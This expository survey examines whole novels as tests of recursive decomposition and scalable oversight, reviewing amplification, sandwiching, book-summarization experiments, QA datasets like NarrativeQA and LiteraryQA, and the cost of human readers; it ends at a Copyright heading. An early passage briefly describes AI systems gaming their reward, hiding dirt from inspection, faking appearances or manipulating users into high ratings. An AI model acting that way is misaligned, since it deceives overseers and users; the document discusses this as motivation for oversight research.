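# Questions about full-length books as tests of recursive decomposition

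## Why whole books stand in for work people cannot check

Recursive decomposition means dividing a task that is too large for one person into smaller tasks, dividing those again where needed, and combining the results until they answer the original question. AI safety researchers study the method because it might let people supervise AI systems on work that nobody could check in full. In one test, an AI system summarizes a novel piece by piece, or answers questions about it, and people who have read the whole book grade the result.

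Such a method is needed because training a machine-learning system requires a signal of which outputs are better. In Go the rules supply that signal, and a person can supply it for labeling photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where neither source works, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. They called these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a machine did it. The results would eventually provide a signal, but for a transit system that would take about ten years.

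In practice, people fall back on something easier to measure. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues considered a machine that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers check for visible dirt instead, and a machine trained hard on that check may learn to leave dirt where nobody looks. Christiano and colleagues described a larger version of this problem, in which a system rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give correct feedback on AI work that people could not judge unaided.

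### Dividing the work until someone can judge it

Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer directly. H writes several subquestions, passes each one to a copy of the current AI system X, and uses the replies to answer the original question. Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) denotes H and the copies working together. X then trains to predict this team's answers.

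At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that are easy enough to need no help, and X learns to answer those. H can then give easy questions to X and use the replies to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. H with X's help stays modestly better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match that performance. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an enormous team of copies of H. If each question has k subquestions and there are d levels of division, the lowest level alone contains k<sup>d</sup> subquestions.

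To choose between two transit designs, H might ask which one serves passengers better, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction and maintenance, and construction divides again into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. A person can check such an estimate, even if nobody can check the final verdict directly. The division need not be efficient, because the subanswers only have to help a little for the team to outperform X alone.

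In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to judging work rather than doing it. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and its scores are then used to train another system. When people cannot rate the work alone, they get help from assistants they trained earlier on easier jobs. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modeling and gave the example of training an AI system to write fantasy novels. Rating each attempt would mean reading a whole novel, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants to do them with ordinary reward modeling.

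The scheme relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. It also relies on the assistants together examining every aspect of the novel, because training may push any aspect they miss in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the system it helps to train, or whether the process could reduce them.

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied how to divide thinking among people, an approach it calls factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. If every copy can delegate in turn, the second level has 10,000 workers and 2,500 hours of thought, though no worker has seen more than a fragment of the problem. In a 2018 talk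 of the same title, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller noted that such a tree of workers can carry out any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, it must be because people working in short, isolated stretches could not come up with the right procedure.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) groups amplification and recursive reward modeling with several later methods that aim to have weaker systems oversee stronger ones, which then oversee systems stronger still. The later steps depend on the first, and whether the first works is an empirical question that the early experiments could not settle. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written program in place of the human. They said explicitly that this gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

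### Why the test needs a stand-in

When a task is beyond human scale, such as writing a transit plan, nobody can tell whether decomposition worked because nobody knows the right answer. Success on a task the overseer can check alone shows little, because the overseer did not need the method. A useful test must therefore be too large or too hard for the overseer but have an answer that someone else can establish.

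In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an arrangement in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into a research program in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts understand the task but cannot do it reliably, and the model has most of the knowledge required but may not use it as they wish. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The non-experts keep working until they trust the model's answers. Experts grade the answers only after that. The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt, because no one will be able to grade the answers of systems that surpass every expert.

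Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. One of the two tasks used stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story and could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Across the two tasks, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. They worked with the assistant only through conversation, so the experiment did not specifically test decomposition.

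People hired as non-experts can easily turn out not to need help. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for the stories but left one out of the results, because that person answered 89% of the questions correctly without help, against 49% for the other four. Five minutes with a story was enough for that reader, but a full-length novel is much more likely to keep people from answering unaided.

### From a film review to a novel

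Before anyone tried whole books, Ought (2020) ran a small experiment with the same structure, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for it from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated whether it held, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

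Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments and scoring thresholds that Ought chose after seeing the data, 11 of 49 claims passed. Ten of those were true, but 14 true claims failed. Under other thresholds, only 60% of the claims that passed were true, and Ought called the method brittle. In one mistake that is relevant to novels, a quotation describing a film's activists as rich kids seemed to support the claim that they were high-school students. The review as a whole made clear that they were older, but no short quotation from it could establish that. Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about entire collections of books.

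A year later, at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) extended the work to books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a model to summarize short passages and then groups of those summaries, until it produced one summary of the whole book. The people who supervised a given step judged the output only against the text the model had received for that step, so they did not need to have read the book. For the final grading, two people read each of 40 recent books in full, which takes many hours, and rated the finished summaries. The supervisors therefore had the role of Cotra's non-experts, and the full readers had the role of the experts.

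Whole books were an imperfect stand-in for work people cannot check, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. The book was therefore too long for the model as well as for its supervisors. A bad summary might have resulted from poor oversight or from the model's inability to see the whole text at once. Models that can take in whole books make it possible to separate these two causes.

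### Why fiction

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, chose stories because they are mostly self-contained. The text gives a competent reader of English nearly everything needed to follow the characters and events, including the meanings of invented words such as "muggle" in the Harry Potter books. A grader who has read a novel therefore has almost all the relevant evidence, which is seldom true of a grader who has read a report on economic policy.

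Fiction is also hard to summarize by extraction, which means copying out a document's most important sentences. Extraction can work tolerably well on a news article whose opening lines give the gist, but almost any single sentence in a novel describes some small action or remark, and no selection of them adds up to the plot. The summary has to be abstractive, restating the story in new words at a higher level. Wu and colleagues picked narrative fiction because they believed it was the hardest kind of book to summarize.

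One reason Paul Christiano, who managed the OpenAI project with Jan Leike, cared about it is that the human data the method needs does not grow with the length of the book, or grows perhaps with its logarithm. If each summary condenses ten pieces of text, a book ten times as long adds one level to the tree of summaries. People may have to supervise that new level, but they do not have to supply ten times as many ratings. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when a model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary joining those passages together, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level.

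Christiano expected a model trained directly on whole books to write better summaries than the simple version of decomposition. To catch up, decomposition would need cleverer ways to divide the task. For example, when an unfamiliar character appears in chapter two, the system should be able to ask a model that has read chapter one about that character. The effort is worthwhile because, if decomposition cannot compete, developers will have to train on whatever they can measure for the task as a whole once people can no longer oversee the work directly. They will judge a plan by whether it earned a high reward when someone ran it, because nobody can tell beforehand whether it is a good plan.

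### Where the analogy gives out

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the target as tasks whose outputs are "difficult or time-consuming" for people to evaluate. Books take a long time to read, but most are not conceptually difficult, and conceptually difficult tasks may matter most. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case for factored cognition was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks building concepts and habits of thought, and it is unclear how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each could substitute for that preparation. Following a novel rarely requires preparation of this kind.

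The experts in a book test are people who have read the book, which any literate person can do. A clinician grading medical advice knows things that non-experts could not learn in a week, so success with novels is weak evidence that decomposition can make up for that difference in knowledge.

The text of a novel is also fixed and comes in a convenient order, so Wu and colleagues could let a simple program cut each book into pieces, and nobody had to work out what the subtasks should be. The transit planner has to work that out, and must also look for evidence outside the proposal, about passengers and costs that may change once building starts. Books are still hard in some respects, since a theme can build up from details too slight for any chapter summary to mention. But because books avoid the planner's difficulties, success on them leaves most of the harder work untested, though failure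 even with good divisions would be a bad sign for that work.

Other stand-ins cover some of what books leave out, such as overseers who lack technical knowledge as well as time. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* by applying sandwiching to website planning. Their system divides a vague request into a tree of small decisions, and the user only has to pick or rank options at each one. When GPT-5 wrote the plan, it met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Language models played the users and did the scoring in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence about people than the book experiments are. Practical use seems further off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols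 of this family in production.

### The two tasks

Tests on books use one of two tasks, summarizing or answering questions. Summarizing draws on the entire text and divides naturally into passages, but a book has no single correct summary, so somebody has to judge each attempt. Answering questions gives the grader something definite to compare against. Kočiský and colleagues observed that readers usually cannot reproduce a document after finishing it but can often say who the important people were, what happened and how it all connects. In a talk, Stuhlmüller used a one-line question, why the protagonist of some book crashed the car, to show where division becomes necessary. The book is far too large to send with the question. Wu and colleagues combined the two tasks by giving a question-answering model their summaries in place of the books.

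## Questions written from plot summaries

Writing questions about a novel and settling the right answers would take about twelve hours of reading per book if people worked from the novel itself. In 2017, Kočiský and colleagues avoided this by having people write questions from Wikipedia plot summaries, then tested whether AI systems could answer them from the full stories. Their dataset, NarrativeQA, is probably still the best-established test of question answering on long fiction. Many of its strengths and weaknesses come from using summaries.

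### Making NarrativeQA

Kočiský and colleagues collected books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and film scripts from several websites. They matched each story by title to a plot summary on Wikipedia, and annotators checked the matches because a novel and its film adaptation often share a title. Suitable summaries were hard to find, which limited the size of the collection. It contains 1,567 stories according to the paper's text, but 1,572 according to its table and the three sets into which the data is split. Of the 1,572, 783 are books and 789 are film scripts.

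Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then each wrote ten questions with answers from a single summary, without seeing the story. Their instructions were to imagine testing students who had read the whole story but not the summary. They had to avoid yes/no questions and questions about the author or actors. They also had to use their own words, and the website blocked them from copying text. An answer could be a word, a phrase or a short sentence.

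This produced about 30 questions per story and 46,765 in total. Annotators then judged whether each question could be answered from the summary and, if it could, wrote a second answer. They rejected only 2.3% of the questions, so most have two reference answers, which are used to score a system's answer. The summaries average about 650 tokens and the stories about 60,000, though the longest story has more than 430,000. The average answer is under five tokens long.

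One reason for writing the questions from summaries was that a summary takes minutes to read. The other was that people who write questions with the full text in front of them tend to ask about a single sentence. Kočiský and colleagues had seen this in earlier datasets, where a system could often succeed by finding the sentence that most resembled the question. One sentence of a plot summary may condense several chapters, so a question about it is more likely to require information from distant parts of the story. *ReadTwice* (2021), which describes a system for reading very long documents, gives the same reason for using NarrativeQA.

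Most of the questions are about the plot. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, had annotators classify 1,000 of them and found that about three quarters were about events. About 41% were about how one event related to another, such as why a character named Barabas is angry at the governor of Malta (the governor robbed him).

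Every valid question in NarrativeQA can be answered from a summary that reduces a whole story to a page or two. The questions therefore don't cover details that the summary leaves out, or how the book is written. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) noted in *TVSHOWGUESS* that only a small portion of the questions are about characters, and that these are mainly about simple facts such as age, birthplace and profession. NarrativeQA is suited to testing generated summaries, as Wu and colleagues did, because a good plot summary should contain many of the answers. But a system could do well on it while missing most of what makes a novel worth reading.

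### One question and its evidence

One question about the film *Jacob's Ladder* asks which injury kills Jacob. The reference answer is "A bayonete [sic] stabbing to his gut". In the summary, Jacob runs into the jungle in terror, and an attacker he cannot see stabs him in the gut with a bayonet. In a later sentence, military doctors in a triage tent declare him dead. Someone with the summary only has to connect these two sentences.

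In the script, the same two facts are nearly a whole film apart. In an early scene, an attacker drives a bayonet into Jacob's stomach, but the scene does not reveal whether Jacob survives. At the end, a doctor in a field hospital takes off his mask and says that Jacob is gone. As a result, nothing in the scene that contains the answer matches the word "fatal" in the question, and a search for Jacob's death leads to the hospital scene, which does not name the injury.

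This is a good test for recursive decomposition. Whoever summarizes the early scene has to mention the stabbing without knowing it will be fatal, and whoever summarizes the last scene has to mention the death without knowing its cause. Someone at a higher level, who sees both summaries, can then connect the two events. If either detail is lost before then, the question can't be answered.

An easier question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*, and the answer is "her son". In the script, Dana is with a baby carriage when a man named Frank makes faces at the baby and compliments her on her "good-looking kid". A reader has to infer the relationship from the dialogue, but this passage is enough to do so.

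### The first scores

Kočiský and colleagues scored each answer by the words it shared with the reference answers. One of their measures, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the system's answer and a reference, even if other words come between them. If this series has L words, the system's answer m and the reference n, precision is L/m, the share of the system's answer that matches, and recall is L/n, the share of the reference that matches. The score in its simplest form is the harmonic mean of the two, 2L/(m + n), usually multiplied by 100.

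In the Dana and Oscar example, the reference answer "her son" scores 100. Two of the four words in "Oscar is her son" match the two-word reference, so it scores 2 × 2/(4 + 2), or 67 out of 100. "Dana's child" scores zero although it is right, and the wrong answer "not her son" scores 80.

To find out how well a system could do by copying from the text, Kočiský and colleagues built an "oracle", a search program that received the correct answer and looked for the closest span of the same length. The table gives its Rouge-L scores on the test questions, along with those of the systems that had to find the answers themselves.

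| Method | Given the summary | Given the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that already has the answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Model that selects a span of text | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Model that builds an answer from words in the text | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The oracle's score fell by ten points when it searched stories instead of summaries, even though a story has about a hundred times as much text. The workers had taken much of their wording from the summaries, and the same facts often appear in the stories in other words. The drop was much larger for the span-selecting model, which had been the best of the three on summaries.

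None of these models could process a full story. A retrieval program split the story into 200-word chunks and selected up to 20 that most resembled the question, and the model read only those. The best score, 14.0, was less than a point higher than that of a model trained on other questions and answers but given none of the story. On a separate task, picking the right answer from all the answers written for the same story, the model given none of the story did better than the one reading the chunks.

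Kočiský and colleagues also reported a human score of 57.0, which they calculated by comparing one reference answer with the other. Both writers had read only the summary. The same figure appears beside the results for full stories, where it is easy to mistake for the score of people who had read them, but the study never tested such people. The figure shows that two people who know the right answer often phrase it differently, so 100 is not a realistic target. Comparing it with the systems' scores is also slightly unfair to the humans, who had only one reference to match while the systems had two.

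Four years later Mou and colleagues raised the best score on full stories to 29.2, using stronger language models and better retrieval. When they let the retrieval program use the correct answer in its search, the score rose to 39.3, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right passages. They also tested a newer model without giving it any of the text, and it scored 16.8, higher than the best story-reading model of 2017. The newer model may have guessed well or remembered the stories. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system has read the story.

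Published NarrativeQA results often come from plot summaries rather than full books. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models known as HELM, gives models the summary and one question per story. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) also uses only the summaries. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) uses the stories, but only 40, each between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens long. Because the 2017 scores were much lower on stories than on summaries, none of these results can substitute for a result on full-length novels.

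### Repairing the questions and texts

In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) re-examined NarrativeQA's test set and found that some of the difficulty came from mistakes in the data. Eight of its 177 books had been paired with the wrong summary, despite the original checks, so their 320 questions could not be answered from the supplied text. Bonomo and colleagues removed these books, along with 20 plays, 11 works that were not narratives and all the film scripts, which left 138 books. They then stripped out web formatting, Project Gutenberg's headers and legal notices, which shortened the average book by about 3,000 tokens.

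Some of the questions and reference answers were faulty too. One question asked why a new ship was brought in from Liverpool, but the summary said it was a new crew. Another asked how a character named Zuleika chose to leave Oxford. She took a train, but one of the reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students." Bonomo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, compare the remaining 4,223 questions and their answers with the summaries and rewrite the faulty ones. It changed 38% of the 4,223, though many of the changes only improved the wording.

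Two of the researchers checked the model's corrections for 20 books. About 95% were right when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but only 65% were right when it had changed both, so Bonomo and colleagues dropped all 308 such questions. After they also removed duplicates, 3,785 questions remained.

The repaired dataset is cleaner than NarrativeQA, but it still tests what the summaries contain. An acceptable question had to be answerable from the summary alone, and the model made its corrections without consulting the book. If a Wikipedia author had misremembered the plot, the mistake would have survived.

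### Scoring answers in different words

A correct reference answer does not help much if the scoring method cannot recognize a paraphrase. "He was bayoneted in the stomach" correctly answers the *Jacob's Ladder* question but shares no words with the reference above, so its Rouge-L score is zero. In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which a system answered "two men" and the reference was "drug dealers", though the summary made clear that these were the same people. Human raters gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its Rouge-L score was zero.

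Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that word overlap worked fairly well overall. They took 500 answers that one system wrote from NarrativeQA summaries, left out exact matches, and compared automatic scores with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.71 for Rouge-L and 0.75 for METEOR, a measure that also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. *MOCHA* (2020), a later dataset of human ratings, reports lower correlations for NarrativeQA answers, 0.50 for Rouge-L and 0.62 for METEOR, but uses a different correlation coefficient.

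Bonomo and colleagues tested whether the measures rank systems correctly, which is what matters when researchers compare methods. Seven language models answered 500 LiteraryQA questions each, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each measure's ranking of the models with the human ranking. Seven models make 21 pairs, so τ is (A − D)/21, where A is the number of pairs that the measure and the human raters order the same way and D is the number they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

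Rouge-L's ranking was almost unrelated to the human ranking (τ = 0.06), while METEOR's τ was 0.44. Bonomo and colleagues also had three language models rate the answers. When the models were given only the reference answers for comparison, their τ was between 0.33 and 0.45. When they were also given the plot summary, it was between 0.52 and 0.69, probably because they could then accept correct answers that were not among the reference answers.

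The systems in the earlier study tended to copy words from the text, which made their answers resemble the references. Newer models use their own words and differ in how much they write. On the full LiteraryQA test set, Rouge-L ranked NExtLong-8B first of the seven models and Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth. Prometheus 2, the judge that agreed best with people, ranked Claude first and NExtLong last on a sample of the same answers. Using Rouge-L to compare two ways of reading a book might therefore measure which one gives shorter answers.

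The case for model judges is weaker than the case against Rouge-L. With only seven systems, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.98 for Prometheus 2 with summaries and from 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR, so the experiment does not establish that the judge is better than METEOR. The figures from Bonomo and colleagues also contradict their claim that every judge agreed more closely with people on the cleaned questions than on the originals. Prometheus 2 improved from 0.22 to 0.45 when it had only the references, but GPT-4.1 fell from 0.35 to 0.33, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.58 to 0.52 when it had the summaries.

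Researchers have begun to use model judges on LiteraryQA. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark an answer right if it matched either reference in meaning, and wrong otherwise. Its best systems, built on two open-weight models of different sizes, got 59.5% and 69.2% of the questions right. These percentages are much easier to interpret than a Rouge-L score of 29, though they are only as good as the judge and the references. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, also from 2026, still uses Rouge-L.

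### Letting a model write the questions

NarrativeQA needed paid workers for every question, and its stories average only about 60,000 tokens. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions about longer books. They chose 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, most of them over 100,000 tokens. Each had an informative page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. A model discarded sections of each page that contained criticism or facts a reader could not get from the novel, such as those about film adaptations.

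For each remaining section, a model wrote several search queries about different parts of it, and a retrieval program found the three most relevant passages in the novel for each query. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote questions and answers from the encyclopedia section and these passages. It therefore had some of the original text as well as a plot overview, while NarrativeQA's workers had only an overview. The systems being tested get the novel but not the encyclopedia page, so DeepSeek-R1 can write questions that it could not have answered from the book alone.

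This produced 11,584 questions, which then went through three filters. First, Du and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers a model with web access could confirm. Next, to remove questions nobody would naturally ask, they counted Google results for each question's keywords and dropped any question whose count was below 0.01% of the highest count for that novel. Finally, they had four leading models try to answer without the book and dropped any question that at least one model answered correctly. This last filter removed most of the questions, and 1,124 remained.

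Du and colleagues checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand and judged all of them answerable from the novel, but only 95 completely correct. A perfect reader would therefore lose a few points to faulty questions, and a difference of two or three points between strong systems may mean little.

The filters also limit which questions the test can include. An answer has to be confirmable online, so questions about details that only a careful reader would notice are likely to be dropped at the first step, even if those details were in the text given to DeepSeek-R1. The number of search results is a crude measure of what readers want to know, and it favors topics people already discuss. SagaScale uses much longer books than NarrativeQA and draws partly on their text, but its questions still depend on what people have written about those books.

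## What it costs to consult people who have read the book

Someone who has read a novel can answer questions that no encyclopedia page covers and can judge a summary however it is worded. Wu and colleagues needed such readers to grade their finished book summaries. Their labelers, the people they paid to write and judge summaries, took on average over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. The table compares these times with those for a leaf, a passage of about 600 tokens at the bottom of the tree of summaries.

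| Task | Reading | Writing or judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a leaf passage | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of a leaf passage | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The same, when three comparisons share one reading | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Summarize a whole book | over 12 hours | over 1 hour | over 13 hours |

In practice the shared comparisons took only 1.8 minutes each, perhaps because the three in a set usually involved the same three summaries. Across the tree, labelers generally spent 10 to 15 minutes writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons. Thirteen hours is at least 52 times as long. Wu and colleagues estimated that labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the time they spent on roughly 100,000 small summaries and comparisons.

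Decomposition let the researchers train without having people read whole books, but the final grading still required it. Two people read and summarized each of the 40 test books. At 13 hours per person per book, this took 40 × 2 × 13 = 1,040 hours before any rating began. That is half a year of full-time work for one person, and enough time to write 9,600 leaf summaries.

Researchers normally choose a model's settings on one set of books and report its results on another. Wu and colleagues could not afford to have people read a second set, so they used the 40 test books to pick the best setting for their baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries. They acknowledged that this may have made the baseline look better than it was.

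### Hiring people who have already read the book

The obvious way to cut the cost is to hire people who have already read the book for pleasure. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, who said they had read English books published in 2023 or 2024. The researchers then bought electronic copies of 26 books these readers named. For each book, a reader checked five model-written summaries claim by claim, which took about 11 hours and paid $200, or $40 per summary. The total for all 26 books was $5,200.

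Not paying for reading time saved roughly half the cost, because judging the summaries took nearly as long as reading a book. The pay works out at about $18 an hour, so 12 hours of paid reading would have added about $220 per book. At the same rate, the 1,040 hours that Wu and colleagues needed would cost about $19,000.

Hiring existing readers also means accepting the books they like. Of the 26 books, 12 were at least partly romance, 24 were by women, only one was nonfiction, and two came out before 2023. A ranking of models on these books might not hold for other kinds of fiction, especially since some genres are harder for models than others.

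It is hard to get second opinions from people who have already read the book. Wu and colleagues always had a second reader because they paid people to do the reading. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of their 26 books. Even if they had found more, each additional set of judgments would have cost $200 to $250 and taken about 10 hours.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, recruited existing readers on a larger scale to create a test called NoCha. It covers 67 books, including a few that readers had as advance copies. Instead of judging summaries, the 18 paid readers and five volunteers wrote pairs of claims about a book, one true and one false, for a model to tell apart. They wrote 6 to 10 pairs an hour, and the paid readers received $3 to $5 per pair. Each book yielded about 15 pairs, because good ideas became much harder to find after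 the first 10 or 15.

The reported cost was $3,330 for 1,001 pairs. Two of the researchers also spent about 160 hours each corresponding with the readers and checking their work, while the readers needed only 100 to 170 hours to write the pairs. At the readers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, the researchers' 320 hours would have added $5,760 to $9,600. Published costs of this kind usually cover only payments to outsiders, so they can make a labor-intensive method look affordable.

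### What readers remember, and whether they read the book

A person who finished a novel months ago will have forgotten some of it. Kim and colleagues therefore showed the full text beside the claims and included a keyword search. They told readers that they should already have read the whole book closely, but did not expect them to reread it.

Searching the text works well for checking a claim about a named object or place, but it helps much less when the claim describes something that never happened. One reader rejected a claim that a character named Patricia confronts another named June, because no such confrontation takes place. To be sure of that, a reader has to remember the book well or check every scene in which Patricia might appear. Readers also said they could tell at once whether a claim about a theme was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. One said the only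 accurate citation for claims about style would be the whole book.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework*, argue that people judging from memory can verify only surface-level content. This seems too strong for readers who can search the text, but it is a fair worry about small details. Kim and colleagues checked whether their readers were consistent. They found 46 claims that appeared with the same meaning in the first and last summaries a reader judged, and the reader gave both versions the same label every time, so the labels were evidently not arbitrary. But a reader who misremembers a scene will probably misjudge it the same way in all five summaries, and only a second reader could reveal the error.

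It is also hard to verify that someone has read a book. Kim et al. and Karpinska et al. both relied on readers' own reports. They also asked for written reasons, which makes bluffing harder, but someone with a searchable text could find plausible quotations without reading the rest. Better evidence comes from six of the NoCha books, for which Karpinska et al. paid new readers $285 to label 152 claims. The new readers agreed with the original labels on 148, which would be very unlikely if either group had been guessing. Wu et al. had each labeler write a summary before rating any summaries, which at least gave the researchers something to inspect.

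Authors already know their own stories, so they can judge summaries quickly. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid nine writers $50 per story to submit unpublished short stories and judge three model-written summaries of each. A writer needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of a story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. The method would be difficult to extend to novels. All 25 stories were under 10,000 tokens, and even at that length the researchers noted that each author has a limited number of good, finished, unpublished stories and that not many writers are willing to join such a study. Authors may also judge summaries differently from other readers, because they know what they meant to convey.

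### Getting more from each reading

Once someone has spent 12 hours reading a book, it makes sense to ask them for more than one judgment. The labelers who read Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* for Wu and colleagues had at least 15 model-written summaries to rate, so the reading time came to at most 48 minutes per summary.

Those ratings carry less information than 15 ratings from different people, because they share one reader's memory, taste and severity. If any two of a reader's n ratings have correlation ρ, the n ratings are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ratings for estimating an average score. With ρ = 0.5, five ratings are worth 1.7 independent ones and fifteen are worth only 1.9. Comparisons between models suffer less, since a harsh reader is likely to be harsh to all of them. Wu and colleagues allowed for this correlation by averaging the ratings for each book before calculating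 their margins of error, so extra summaries of the same book made its average more precise but did not count as extra books.

Wu and colleagues had less success asking a contractor to write several summaries of the same text, because contractors had difficulty making them distinct. *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using different questions about each text. It used 100 science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, which take 20 to 40 minutes to read. For each story, one writer made up four questions, such as how two groups of characters relate to each other over its course, and the fifth was always what the plot was. Four writers then answered all five at length, so the 100 stories produced 500 questions and 2,000 answers.

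Each writer also reviewed the other three writers' answers. Checking an answer normally requires reading the story, but these reviewers had already read it and thought about the same questions. Reading and writing took 40 to 120 minutes, and reviewing took another 20 to 30. The Upwork writers received $13 for writing and $8 for reviewing, plus bonuses that averaged $6.25 and $5.57. The total was $32.82 for five answers, or $6.56 each. The writing bonuses depended on how the reviewers ranked the answers, so writers were judging their competitors. To discourage unfair rankings, Wang and colleagues paid reviewers for agreeing with the overall ranking.

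Wang and colleagues later hired people to rate answers written by models, and paid an extra $8 to anyone who had not yet read the story. The stories average about 5,200 words and the NoCha books about 98,500, or 19 times as many. At the same rates, reading one of those books would cost roughly $150 and take 6 to 13 hours, which is consistent with the 12 hours that Wu and colleagues measured. The payment for reading a novel would then be close to the $200 that Kim and colleagues paid for judging five summaries.

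### Avoiding the reading altogether

Some questions about a summary can be answered without reading the book. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired four people to mark whatever confused them in model-written summaries of 100 new books, such as a character who appears without explanation. Marking each summary took about 30 minutes and cost $15, for a total of 100 hours and $3,000 with two summaries per book. They measured coherence, meaning whether a summary makes sense to someone who has not read the book. A summary with an entirely invented plot could still do well, so this kind of test cannot show whether decomposition preserved the story.

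Study guides such as SparkNotes contain summaries by people who have read the books. Wu and colleagues noted that such collections typically cover only hundreds of well-known books, and one they cited had 439. These guides are often in models' training data. They also have no clear license, according to Wang and colleagues, so researchers who build a dataset from them cannot legally distribute it, and instead ask others to collect the pages again.

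Several recent tests keep human readers but give them only pieces of a book. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), a test built from public-domain novels, a language model wrote the questions and ten undergraduates checked whether each could be answered from the passage supplied with it. Deng and colleagues used 16 recent novels and tied every question to one chunk of 4,000 tokens. The model under test receives the whole novel, but the judge, which is also a model, needs only the chunk and a list of facts drawn from it. Three graduate students checked samples of the results and agreed with the automatic judgments more than 90% of the time. Deng and colleagues claim costs up to 25 times lower than those of another automatic evaluator, but this comparison doesn't show how much they saved on human readers. Their method cannot easily test whether a model has connected events in distant chapters, since each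 question comes from one place in the book.

*LongNovel* (2026) describes a test using 29 Chinese novels. Its 16 annotators worked on units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person summarized each unit, and two others revised the summary. The researchers then joined these summaries to make references for longer stretches of up to about 100,000 tokens. This is a practical way to get careful human summaries without anyone reading a whole novel, but it provides poor ground truth for testing recursive decomposition because it also breaks the book into parts. Someone summarizing an early chapter may leave out a detail that matters only later, like the stabbing in *Jacob's Ladder*, and the reference would then lack the same detail as the summary it was supposed to test.

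### Copyright

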